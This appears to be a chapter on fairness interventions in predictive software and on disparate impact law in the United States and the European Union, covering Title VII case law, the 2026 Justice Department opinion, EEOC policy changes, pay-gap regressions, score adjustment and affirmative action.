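The study shows that an assumption about which group is disadvantaged can reverse the effect of a correction, and that someone who sees only the adjusted predictions may not notice. But it covers one college and uses the researchers' own versions of published methods, so it does not measure how often colleges make these mistakes.

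### Choosing a better intervention

Defenders of these tools can reply that most of the harms come from bad targets and careless use, which a better-chosen intervention would avoid. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates, an approach they call levelling up. For example, a hospital might require its programme to identify at least 80% of future cancers in each group. The hospital would have no reason to lower the rate for white patients from 90%, because that would not bring Black patients closer to the minimum. The proposal permits a loss to one group only when it is necessary to help another.

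The bank could level up by approving 90% of each group. Nobody in A would lose a loan, and 200 more people in B would receive one. Of these, 150 would repay and 50 would default, so even this scheme would harm some of the people it was meant to help. The bank's profit would fall by the same 50 units as under the other two schemes, but it would need money for 1,800 loans instead of 1,600. If it could not raise that money, each extra loan to B would mean one fewer for A. Requiring a minimum rate also does not settle how high that rate should be.

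Other harms are easier to avoid. The program Obermeyer studied needed a better label, because adjusting its cut-offs would not have made costs a good measure of health. For the symptomless disease, a better test would help people in A far more than treating more of them at random. The college in Ontario could have asked students and advisers how being flagged affected them before deciding which group to favour. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* likewise recommends measuring more carefully, involving the people affected, and looking for remedies beyond the program. It also questions whether developers have the authority to decide how to distribute benefits and burdens, and recommends that they at least publish the moral reasoning behind their choices.

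An organisation that buys its software may be unable to make the right repair even when it knows the cause. The college could not have changed the label, the training data or the inputs of a vendor's program. McConvey and colleagues therefore recommend that purchase contracts require vendors to disclose how they built the model, provide for regular audits, and give the buyer the right to have the model retrained when circumstances change.

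## When the law treats a disparity as discrimination

An American employer can break the law by using a hiring rule that excludes more people from one group than from another, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts use a three-step test to decide claims of disparate impact, the American term for indirect discrimination. A gap between groups meets only part of the first step. Lawyers disagree about whether the test exists to catch employers who hide their motives or to remove needless barriers to work. In June 2026, the Justice Department endorsed the first view.

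### The three steps

*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the steps for a disparate-impact case that Congress wrote into the statute in 1991. First, the worker must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

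At the lorry firm, 60% of applicants from A and 30% of those from B have a licence, so the licence rule has a disparate impact. If the job is driving a lorry, the firm passes the second step easily. A rejected applicant could suggest that the firm hire people without licences and pay for their lessons, but the firm would answer that this costs more and leaves lorries idle for months. The claim would probably fail, and the gap in hiring would remain. If the job is moving boxes in the warehouse, the firm has to explain how a lorry licence is relevant to the work.

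*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes a real case from the same industry. Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, from 2021 to 2025. In 2021, the agency secured relief for women whom a trucking company had refused to hire as drivers solely because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was job-related, and many of the women had already done such work successfully.

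Courts can order an employer that loses such a case to drop the practice, hire the people it excluded and pay them lost wages. The 1991 statute allows further damages, such as compensation for distress, only for intentional discrimination.

### From Griggs to the 1991 statute

The Supreme Court created the doctrine in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a diploma and used a general intelligence test, though neither was significantly related to performance in the jobs. The lower courts had found that the company did not intend to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against it. The Court held that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them, and wanted employers to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers".

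In 1978, the EEOC and three other federal bodies issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. The employer can do this with any of three kinds of study. A criterion study checks whether people who score well on a test later do the job well. A content study checks whether the test is a fair sample of the work, such as having lorry drivers reverse into a loading bay. A construct study checks whether the test measures a trait that matters for the job, such as spatial awareness.

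The Supreme Court made claims harder to win in 1989, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*. The unskilled workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery were mostly nonwhite, and those in better jobs were mostly white. A lower court had ruled that this contrast was enough to start a claim. The Supreme Court disagreed because many innocent causes could produce such a pattern, and it required workers to identify the practice responsible. It also ruled that an employer needed only to produce some evidence of a business reason, which the worker then had to disprove.

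Congress overturned the second of these rulings in 1991, so the employer again has to prove business necessity. Workers must still identify the specific practice they are challenging, but if the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, they can challenge the whole process. This exception could matter for hiring software that combines hundreds of inputs into one score.

### The four-fifths rule

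The statute does not specify how large a disparity must be. Under a rule of thumb in the 1978 guidelines, called the four-fifths or 80% rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. Courts also look at statistical significance, often by asking whether the gap is more than about two standard deviations from zero. If an employer treats both groups alike, chance produces a gap that large only about one time in 20.

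The two tests can disagree, as the first and third rows of this table show.

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence holders in Case 2 | 30 of 60 (50%) | 10 of 30 (33%) | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Same rates, four times as many people | 120 of 240 (50%) | 40 of 120 (33%) | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| A very large employer | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,800 of 10,000 (48%) | 0.96 | 2.8 |

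The lorry firm in Case 2 fails the four-fifths rule, but chance could easily explain its figures. Two more hires from B would have raised the ratio to 0.8, which passes. The large employer passes comfortably, although chance is unlikely to explain its gap and equal rates would have meant 200 more hires from B.

The four-fifths rule and the significance test can give different results because the ratio measures the size of the gap, while the significance test measures how hard the gap is to attribute to chance. In the audit by Kline and colleagues, the contact rate for Black names was 92% of the rate for white names, so the firms as a group would pass the four-fifths rule even though the audit found discrimination. Under the guidelines, agencies may act on a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant, and may disregard a larger one that is based on small numbers.

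The ratio also depends on whether the investigator counts successes or failures. If 98% of group A and 92% of group B pass a background check, the ratio of pass rates is 0.94. But 8% of B fail, compared with 2% of A, so members of B are four times as likely to lose the job because of the check.

### Evidence of intent or an unnecessary barrier

On one reading of the law, which we can call the evidence reading, a disparity matters because it can reveal a hidden intention to discriminate. Few employers admit to one. But suppose the warehouse manager learns that a short practical test would pick good workers just as well as the licence rule, cost no more and exclude fewer people from B. A manager who keeps the licence rule anyway may well like that it excludes more of them. The three steps rule out chance, business reasons and the lack of an alternative in turn, which leaves intent as the most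 likely explanation.

On the other reading, the barrier reading, the law requires employers to remove unnecessary barriers whatever they intended. The two readings lead to different conclusions about a manager who copied the licence rule from the advertisement for drivers without thinking. The manager didn't mean to exclude anyone, so on the evidence reading there is nothing to expose. On the barrier reading, the rule is unlawful because it keeps people in B out of jobs they could do and the firm doesn't need it.

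The evidence and barrier readings are both detective uses of a disparity. The evidence reading uses it to find direct discrimination, while the barrier reading treats indirect discrimination as a wrong in itself. Neither requires an employer to close a gap that a necessary rule produces.

Supporters of the evidence reading begin with Title VII, which bans treating people worse "because of" their race or sex, a phrase they take to refer to motives. Their stronger argument is constitutional. The Supreme Court has held since 1976 that a neutral law does not violate the guarantee of equal protection merely because it affects one race more than another. But the guarantee does limit the government's power to classify people by race or press others to do so.

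The Office of Legal Counsel argues that liability for disparities pressures employers to discriminate by race in order to comply with a law against discrimination, because almost every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group. An employer that cannot be sure of proving in court that a requirement is necessary may decide that it is safest to make its results match across racial groups. It might, for example, discard a promotion exam on which white candidates did better, as the city of New Haven did in the dispute that led to *Ricci v. DeStefano*.

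The text of Title VII strongly supports the barrier reading. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), an account of the dispute by the law firm Husch Blackwell, cites a group of former EEOC leaders who point out that the original Act also bans practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. The 1991 provisions do not mention intent in any of the three steps. They also rule out business necessity as a defence to a claim of intentional discrimination, which would be odd if disparate impact were only a way of proving intent. Justice Antonin Scalia, whose separate opinion in *Ricci* is the main source for the evidence reading, thought the provisions arguably too broad to fit that reading, since they give no defence to an employer who acted in good faith.

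Defenders of the barrier reading answer the worry about quotas with the necessity defence. An employer may keep a requirement that measures ability to do the job, however large the disparity, and so has no need to balance its numbers. Burrows adds, and the Justice Department agrees, that the law protects workers of every race and both sexes. Under another provision of Title VII, nothing in the statute requires preferential treatment because of a statistical imbalance.

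This answer works only if employers can afford to use the defence. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion study under the 1978 guidelines, 25 for a construct study and 19 for a content study, and notes that employers may then have to defend the study in court. A small firm might reasonably prefer to avoid the expense. But a firm can reduce its legal risk by dropping a requirement it cannot justify, without considering the race of any individual applicant. The former EEOC leaders object that the Justice Department has not identified any evidence that the law pushes employers into decisions based on race. *Ricci* shows that this can happen, but one city's decision is weak evidence of how often it does.

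The deeper disagreement is about the motives for race-neutral changes. The Office of Legal Counsel holds that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a firm would be in legal danger if it dropped its licence rule to hire more people from B, but not if it dropped the rule because it was useless. Supporters of the barrier reading say the two purposes are hard to separate, because the disparity often leads a firm to ask whether a rule is useful.

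The Supreme Court has not settled whether disparate impact liability is constitutional, a question it left open in *Ricci* in 2009. In 2015, it accepted disparate impact claims under the federal housing law but warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. Opponents of disparate impact liability cite the 2015 ruling for that warning, and supporters cite it for allowing the claims.

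### The Justice Department's opinion

On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, answered a question from the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent. The office interpreted Title VII as covering only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination", rather than declaring the statute void. It followed the principle that lawyers should, where possible, read a statute in a way that avoids conflict with the Constitution.

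The office relied partly on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court narrowed a section of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. The office also reinterpreted *Griggs*. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect, so the office sees a serious risk of intentional discrimination, despite the lower courts' findings to the contrary. These facts make the evidence reading of *Griggs* more plausible, but the Supreme Court did not base its decision on them.

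The Office of Legal Counsel proposes three limits and considers all of them essential:

- An employer needs to show only that a practice is a rational way of serving a valid business purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements are presumed to be related to the job.
- The worker must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, and must allege facts that make this plausible from the start of the case.
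- The worker must prove that an alternative would have less impact and serve the employer equally well, taking account of cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

The first limit would change most cases. The owner of the lorry firm could say that a licence shows warehouse staff are responsible, and a court might find this rational without any data. The list of presumed requirements also includes the kind of diploma rule that the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. The former EEOC leaders argue that the presumption contradicts the statute, which requires the employer to "demonstrate" necessity and defines "demonstrate" to include persuading the court.

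The second limit is closer to existing law, since the 1991 statute already requires proof that a particular practice causes the disparity. The third concerns alternatives, and Congress told courts to apply the law on these as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the *Wards Cove* decision. The office cites *Wards Cove* for its rule about cost, although the idea also appears in a 1988 opinion that four justices joined.

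Under the opinion, the government can still use disparities, together with other evidence, to prove a pattern of intentional discrimination. The office did not address age discrimination claims, which come under a different statute.

Federal agencies have long treated the office's opinions as controlling, but courts do not have to follow them. Husch Blackwell notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or override Supreme Court precedent, that workers can still sue their employers, and that state and local agencies can enforce their own laws, some of which go further. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that lawyers expect the opinion to be used to ask the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*. A lawyer who advises employers told the outlet that courts are unlikely to hear disputes over many current decisions until after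 President Trump's term, when enforcement may have changed again.

The opinion could still affect what employers measure. Labour economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had been asking for broad audits of pay, promotion and background checks in recent years. Burrows is particularly worried about hiring software. If employers no longer have to show that a program predicts job performance, they have less reason to check whether it does, and a useless program can reject capable people on a far larger scale than a single manager can.

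### Changes at federal agencies

The opinion carries out a policy that President Trump announced in April 2025. Executive Order 14281 aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The order's stated reason, as quoted by the Justice Department, is that such liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. The three-step test, as written, lets employers rebut the presumption by proving necessity, so the order's criticism depends on how hard this is in practice.

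On 23 July 2026, the Education Department removed the disparate impact standard from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race or national origin in federally funded programmes. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the change took effect immediately, without the usual period for public comment. The department had applied the standard most notably to school discipline, because schools suspend and expel Black pupils more often than others. It said the rules had forced schools into racial balancing. Sixty civil rights and education organisations replied that discrimination is not always explicit.

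This change may have more effect than the opinion on Title VII. Congress never added disparate impact to Title VI, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce the disparate impact rules that agencies made under Title VI. Families therefore relied on the government to enforce the standard, while a rejected job applicant can still sue under Title VII.

The EEOC has stopped investigating disparate impact claims, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The agency has also begun to withdraw its guidance, and in October it voted to rescind its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal records, Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. The Office of Legal Counsel had objected to similar advice on background checks.

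The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the 1978 selection guidelines, which include the four-fifths rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The guidelines remain in effect until the agency completes the process. Rescinding them would leave the statute's three steps in place, but employers would lose an official threshold for deciding when a disparity deserves attention.

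### The end of the workforce reports

Since 1966, the EEOC has also required large employers to report the makeup of their workforces. Companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, must file a form called the EEO-1 every year (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). It gives the number of men and women, and of people of each race and ethnicity, in ten broad job categories. The agency proposed abolishing the requirement in July 2026 and voted 2 to 1 to do so on 8 December (NPR, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). In November, it had repealed workforce data requirements for federal agencies (Weinberg, 2026, *News & Commentary*).

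The reports could help detect discrimination by showing investigators where to look, but could not prove it by themselves. They cover the people a company employs, not those who applied, so an investigator cannot use them to calculate selection rates or compare equally qualified applicants. Suppose a lorry firm employs 45 drivers, five of them from B, while similar firms nearby draw a third of their drivers from B. An investigator who saw ten fewer drivers from B than expected could ask the firm for its application records. Without the reports, the agency may hear of the firm only if somebody complains, and rejected applicants rarely know whom a firm hired instead.

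Lucas argues that the EEOC can still subpoena such data during an investigation. That gives the agency evidence about firms it already suspects but does little to help it identify them. Karla Gilbride, the agency's general counsel under President Biden, told NPR that enforcement would become slower and less efficient. Employers may also be worse off, because workforce data can help them defend against a claim.

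The reports also had reparative uses. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, note that the reports helped people track how women and racial minorities had fared since the Civil Rights Act. An employer or campaign group could see, for example, how few women held senior posts in an industry and set a target for change. Household surveys can still provide national figures for many occupations, but not for individual companies.

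Lucas's main objection concerns this second use. In her account, companies published their figures after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, set diversity targets, and then began to hire and promote by race and sex, in some cases paying managers to meet the targets. If they did, a measure that had recorded a gap was now influencing decisions about individuals, which Title VII generally forbids. But a company that wants to set targets can still count its own employees, so ending the reports takes more information from regulators, researchers and the public than from the companies Lucas criticises.

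### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

European Union law explicitly adopts the barrier reading. Under its directive on racial equality, an apparently neutral rule is indirectly discriminatory, whatever the intent behind it, if it would put people of a given racial or ethnic origin at "a particular disadvantage" and is not an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

A claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, which lawyers call a prima facie case. The burden of proof then moves to the employer or other respondent. Statistics can establish a prima facie case, and the conditional demographic disparity measure of Wachter and colleagues is meant to make statistical evidence more consistent. But a claimant can also succeed without statistics, because the legal test uses the words "would put". If an employer advertises for native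 speakers only, a court can see without counting applicants that the rule will exclude people from ethnic minorities more often than others.

The EU has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a sex discrimination case under earlier law, the European Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, a ratio of 0.89. The court said the gap did not appear large enough on its face to suggest discrimination, but that a smaller gap could do so if it persisted over a long period.

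Once the burden has moved, the respondent has to show that the rule is proportionate. The court applied this test strictly in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, too high for residents to read, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering, which the court accepted as a legitimate aim. But the court held that the practice would be unjustified if a less restrictive method could achieve that aim. Even without such a method, the practice would be unlawful if the harm to residents was excessive compared with the benefit.

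The second part of that ruling has no clear counterpart in the three American steps, where an employer that proves necessity loses only if a better alternative exists. The table compares EU law with the two versions of Title VII.

| | Title VII as written in 1991 | Title VII under the 2026 opinion | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant's first task | Prove that a specific practice causes a disparity | The same, with a stricter demand for evidence of cause | Establish facts that suggest a particular disadvantage |
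| Employer's justification | Job-related and consistent with business necessity | A rational way of serving a valid purpose | An appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim |
| Alternatives | Claimant shows that one exists and the employer refuses it | Claimant proves that one works equally well at no greater cost | Employer shows that no less harmful means would do |
| Role of intent | Not mentioned | The evidence must make it likely | None |

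In the warehouse example, an EU court would require the firm to prove that a lorry licence identifies responsible workers, and that references or a trial shift would not do so with less harm to B. Under the 2026 opinion, the firm might only have to offer its explanation for using the licence, and an applicant from B would have to prove that references or a trial shift work just as well and cost no more.

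## What an employer may correct

An employer that finds a gap in its own figures can act before anyone sues, but some remedies treat other workers worse because of their race or sex. Its options, from least to most contested, include dropping a faulty test, redesigning a hiring model, raising the pay of underpaid workers, adjusting test scores, and preferring members of the group that does worse. The evidence it needs depends on the remedy. It can drop a requirement as soon as it finds that the requirement does not predict good work, but to justify a preference it needs figures showing that the group has been largely excluded from a whole type of job. In the United States, an employer may not adjust test scores by race, whatever it finds.

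### Dropping a test

If the warehouse owner finds that people without a lorry licence do the work just as well, the owner can stop requiring one. Licence holders in group A lose an advantage that had nothing to do with the job, and the owner does not need to consider anyone's group. Dropping a test is harder to defend when people have already passed it and the employer objects mainly to the group they belong to.

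The U.S. Supreme Court considered that situation in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consulting firm $100,000 to design the exams. Its staff interviewed officers, rode with them on duty, and drew the written questions from manuals that the fire chief had approved. They also oversampled minority firefighters when they studied the jobs, so that the exams would not unintentionally favour white candidates.

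| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the lieutenant exam | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Passed the captain exam | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

The city had to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers on the list. For the eight lieutenant and seven captain posts, it could have considered 17 white candidates, two Hispanic candidates and no Black candidates. The city's lawyer advised that a statistical disparity alone was enough to justify a race-conscious remedy, and the city threw out the results. White and Hispanic firefighters who would probably have been promoted then sued the city.

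The Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four. It held that the city had rejected the results because the highest scorers were white, which was direct discrimination unless the city had a defence. The firefighters argued that an employer should have a defence only if the test was actually unlawful. The Court thought this too strict, because employers can rarely be certain in advance and would stop trying to comply voluntarily. It also rejected the city's argument that a good-faith belief that the test was unlawful should be enough. That standard was too lax, in the Court's view, because employers would throw out useful exams "at the slightest hint of disparate impact". The Court chose a standard between the two, under which the employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose a disparate impact case if it kept the results.

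The pass rates did not meet this standard. They were far below the four-fifths threshold, and nobody disputed that they were enough to start a claim, but they bear only on the first step of the disparate impact test. The Court found no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the jobs or that an equally valid alternative was available. For example, a different weighting of the written and oral parts would have brought Black candidates into consideration, but the city had no evidence that this weighting would have picked officers equally well.

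The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the gap required the city to "take a hard look at the examinations". The city could have asked the consultant for the technical report its contract provided for, but officials called a meeting about the racial results instead. A study showing that high scorers performed no better as officers than low scorers would have been much stronger evidence than the pass rates.

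Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, would have required only good cause to believe that the city could not defend the exams as a business necessity. She noted that the weights, 60% for the written part and 40% for the oral part, came from a union contract rather than a study of what officers do. This is a fair criticism of the exams, but a lower standard would also make it easier for an employer to discard a sound test because it disliked the result. That would harm the people who had prepared for the test. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, had spent more than $1,000 on study materials and on paying a neighbour to record them.

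### Changing the test in advance

The Court left employers much freer before a test takes place. They may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity, and encourage more people to apply. Before any candidate had earned a place on a promotion list, New Haven could have looked at the racial gaps in scores on its earlier written exams and asked whether a simulated fire would test command better.

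By the same reasoning, employers have grounds to test hiring software on old applications before using it on new ones. If two versions predict performance equally well and one excludes fewer people from B, the firm can choose that version without taking away a job that someone has already been given. A gap in the test results, together with evidence that a different design would work as well, supports this choice.

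State law may require such work even where federal agencies no longer press for it. Clark Hill's *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines* (2026) notes that New Jersey adopted disparate impact rules in December 2025 that cover automated decision tools as well as ordinary selection procedures.

### Raising pay

A pay rise is easier to defend than a preference in hiring because it doesn't take a job or promotion from anyone else. Under the American Equal Pay Act of 1963, an employer that unlawfully pays women less for equal work may not comply by cutting men's wages, even though that would be the cheapest way to close the gap.

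Employers usually look for underpayment with a regression that holds rank, experience and similar factors constant. The unexplained gap is evidence of underpayment only if the regression includes the main factors that legitimately determine pay. This was the issue in *Smith v. Virginia Commonwealth University*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1996. The university had compared professors with the same degrees, rank, tenure status and experience, and found that women earned about $1,300 to $2,000 a year less than men. It raised women's salaries, and five male professors sued.

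The trial judge ruled for the university without a trial. The appeals court reversed that ruling because the study might have had omitted variable bias. The university based salaries partly on merit, but the study's equation had no direct measure of teaching or research. The equation also did not account for former administrators, most of them men, who kept their higher pay when they returned to teaching. The university replied that performance was hard to quantify and that rank already reflected it.

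Adding performance ratings would have met the men's objection. But ratings would be a tainted control if heads of department underrated women, and so would rank if the university was slower to promote women. An employer that wants a defensible finding therefore has to examine how it awards ratings and ranks as well as how it uses them to set pay.

Even a sound regression does not determine who should receive a rise. In *Rudebusch v. Hughes* (2002), the president of Northern Arizona University had raised the pay of women and minority professors who earned less than a regression predicted, but not the pay of white men who also earned less than predicted. Another federal appeals court sent the men's Title VII claim back for trial because the rises might have gone further than necessary to remove the imbalance.

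Suppose, for example, that a university predicts the pay of ten women from the pay of men with the same rank and experience. Five of the women earn £6,000 less than predicted and five earn £2,000 more, so on average the women earn £2,000 less than predicted. Half of the men earn £4,000 less than predicted and half earn £4,000 more.

| Who receives a rise | Women's average compared with the prediction | Men's average compared with the prediction | Remaining gap |
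|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −£2,000 | £0 | £2,000 in men's favour |
| The five lower-paid women, £4,000 each | £0 | £0 | None |
| Every woman below the prediction, up to it | +£1,000 | £0 | £1,000 in women's favour |
| Everybody below the prediction, up to it | +£1,000 | +£2,000 | £1,000 in men's favour |

Bringing every underpaid woman up to the prediction overshoots, because the women who already earned more than predicted keep their advantage. If the university does the same for men, it treats everybody alike but closes only half of the gap. The rises in the second row remove the average gap exactly, at a cost of £20,000, but the regression alone cannot show that each of those five women deserves £4,000. One may earn less because of her sex, and another because she published nothing for ten years. Reviewing individual cases gives better evidence for individual rises, while the regression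 shows whether there is a pattern to explain.

### The 5% trigger in the European Union

Under the European Union's Pay Transparency Directive, adopted in 2023, a pay gap determines when an employer must investigate. Employers with at least 100 workers will have to report the average pay of men and women in each category of workers who do the same work or work of equal value. Employers must judge the value of work by criteria that include skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions.

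An employer must carry out a joint pay assessment with workers' representatives if the pay gap in any category is at least 5% and the employer has neither justified the gap by objective, gender-neutral criteria nor remedied it within six months of reporting it. The assessment covers the reasons for the gap and the measures needed to remove it.

Suppose a haulage firm employs 200 people in two categories, which it has graded as work of different value.

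| | Men | Women | Gap, as a share of men's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 80, earning €20.00 an hour | 20, earning €19.60 | 2% |
| Warehouse staff | 20, earning €15.00 an hour | 80, earning €14.10 | 6% |
| Whole firm | 100, earning €19.00 an hour | 100, earning €15.20 | 20% |

The 20% gap across the firm does not trigger an assessment, but the 6% gap in the warehouse does unless the firm can justify or remedy it. The firm might show that the men earn more because half of them work nights for an extra €1.80 an hour, while none of the women do. That would account for the full €0.90 difference, provided the night premium is an objective criterion and women can get night shifts on equal terms.

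If the firm has no justification, it could raise the women's average to €15.00. The overall gap would then fall only from 20% to about 16%, because most of it comes from having so few women in driving jobs. The trigger works as a detective measure within each category. Anyone trying to close the overall gap would also have to ask why the firm has so few women drivers and whether it has graded warehouse work too low.

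Employers also may not pay unequally for equal work just because the gap is under 5%. A woman driver who earns 2% less than a man for equal work can still bring a claim. Like the four-fifths rule, the threshold determines when a figure needs attention, not whether discrimination has occurred.

Member states had until 7 June 2026 to write the directive into national law. Poland's first law, in force since December 2025, mainly covers job advertisements and recruitment. The Dutch government announced in 2025 that it would miss the deadline and aim for January 2027. Employers with at least 150 workers must submit their first reports by 7 June 2027, and those with 100 to 149 have until 2031. The haulage firm would therefore have until December 2027 to remedy its warehouse gap before the directive required a joint assessment. Workers can already claim equal pay under European law without waiting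 for these reports.

### Adjusting scores

In 1991, Congress banned employers from adding points to one group's test scores, even when they know the test underrates that group. Under Title VII, an employer may not adjust the scores of "employment related tests", use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban ended "race-norming", which meant grading candidates of different races by different standards.

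The ban applies even when an adjustment would make a test more accurate. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) gives the example of a city that promotes firefighters based on a written exam and a field test. The city discovers that the written exam predicts success well for white candidates and poorly for others, while the field test does the reverse. Counting the written exam as 75% of the mark for white candidates and 25% for everyone else would be unlawful, even if the city's only aim were to choose the best captains.

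In a case about Chicago's firefighters, a federal appeals court gave two further examples of forbidden adjustments: adding ten points to every Black candidate's score and altering scores until each racial group had the same average. The court allowed the city to treat scores within a narrow band as equal, since small differences may mean little. But a city that introduced bands to raise Black candidates' rankings would still break the law. Courts have made an exception for some physical tests. For example, they have accepted a requirement of 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women because they considered the two equally demanding.

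If appraisals count as employment-related tests, the ban also rules out the repair described earlier. The employer could not lower the pass mark for a group whose scores managers had marked down, however good its evidence of bias. It could instead have new assessors appraise everybody again, or replace the appraisals with a sample of the work. These remedies cost more, but they do not require the employer to estimate how many points each group has lost.

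In *Ricci*, the U.S. Supreme Court used the ban as an argument against New Haven. The Court reasoned that if an employer may not rescore an exam to change the racial balance of those who pass, the employer may not take the larger step of discarding the exam for that purpose.

### Preferring members of a group

An employer that prefers members of a group gives them an advantage over individual competitors. The Supreme Court first allowed such a preference under Title VII in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). Justice William Brennan described a plan by Kaiser, an aluminium company, and its workers' union that reserved half of the places in a craft training programme for Black employees until the share of Black craft workers in the plant matched the Black share of the local labour force. Only five of the plant's 273 skilled craft workers were Black, although Black workers made up 39% of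 the local workforce. Brian Weber, a white employee, was turned down for the programme in favour of Black colleagues with less seniority.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) extended this reasoning to sex and to promotions. No woman held any of the 238 skilled craft posts in the transport agency of Santa Clara County, California. When a road dispatcher post became vacant, seven applicants qualified for the final choice. Paul Johnson had scored 75 in an interview and Diane Joyce 73. A second panel recommended Johnson, but the agency's director chose Joyce after considering their qualifications, test scores and experience along with the agency's affirmative action plan.

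The Court upheld the choice by six votes to three. It held that an employer may take sex or race into account if there is a "manifest imbalance" in a job category that has traditionally been segregated and the employer's plan does not unnecessarily harm other workers. The agency's plan reserved no posts, treated sex as one factor among several, and aimed to attain a balanced workforce, not to maintain one permanently. Johnson kept his existing job and could apply for later promotions. The Court did not decide whether the plan would also meet the Constitution's stricter limits on public employers, because the case included no constitutional claim.

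In *Johnson*, the employer did not have to show that it had discriminated in order to adopt an affirmative action plan. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that an employer should be able to adopt such a plan only to redress its own past discrimination. The majority replied that few firms would gather evidence that others could use to sue them. A manifest imbalance is therefore a reparative measure, whereas the strong basis in evidence that *Ricci* requires is detective because it concerns the employer's own practice.

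The right comparison for an employer's workforce depends on the job. For training programmes and work that needs no special expertise, the U.S. Supreme Court compared the workforce with the whole local labour force. For jobs that need special training, it used only the people who have that training. Comparing the workforce only with trained craft workers would have defeated the plan in *Weber*, because craft employers had excluded Black workers so thoroughly that few had the skills.

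In Case 1, members of B hold a third of the licences (30 of 90) and a third of the jobs (15 of 45), so there is no imbalance when the firm's hires are compared with licence holders, but there is one when they are compared with all applicants, half of whom belong to B. The Court cited truck driving as a job for which the general population was the right comparison, presumably because many people can learn to do it. But a third of the jobs instead of half is a far smaller imbalance than none of 238, and the firm would also need evidence that lorry driving had traditionally excluded members of B.

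European law is stricter about preferences. *The Conflict Between Algorithmic Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (Poe and El Mestari, 2024) reviews the European Court of Justice's decisions on women's employment. In *Kalanke*, the court rejected a German rule that automatically favoured a woman over an equally qualified man wherever women were under-represented. In *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule because an objective assessment of each candidate could override the preference. The court allowed such a tie-break because stereotypes often lead employers to choose a man over an equally qualified woman.

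A Swedish university went further in *Abrahamsson*. It appointed a woman as professor although the selection board had ranked a man above her, because it considered the difference between them small. The court held that European law forbids preferring a less qualified candidate in this way. Under these rules, the choice between Joyce and Johnson would have depended on whether their scores of 73 and 75 counted as equal. The county's director thought the difference insignificant, but the American trial judge found Johnson better qualified.

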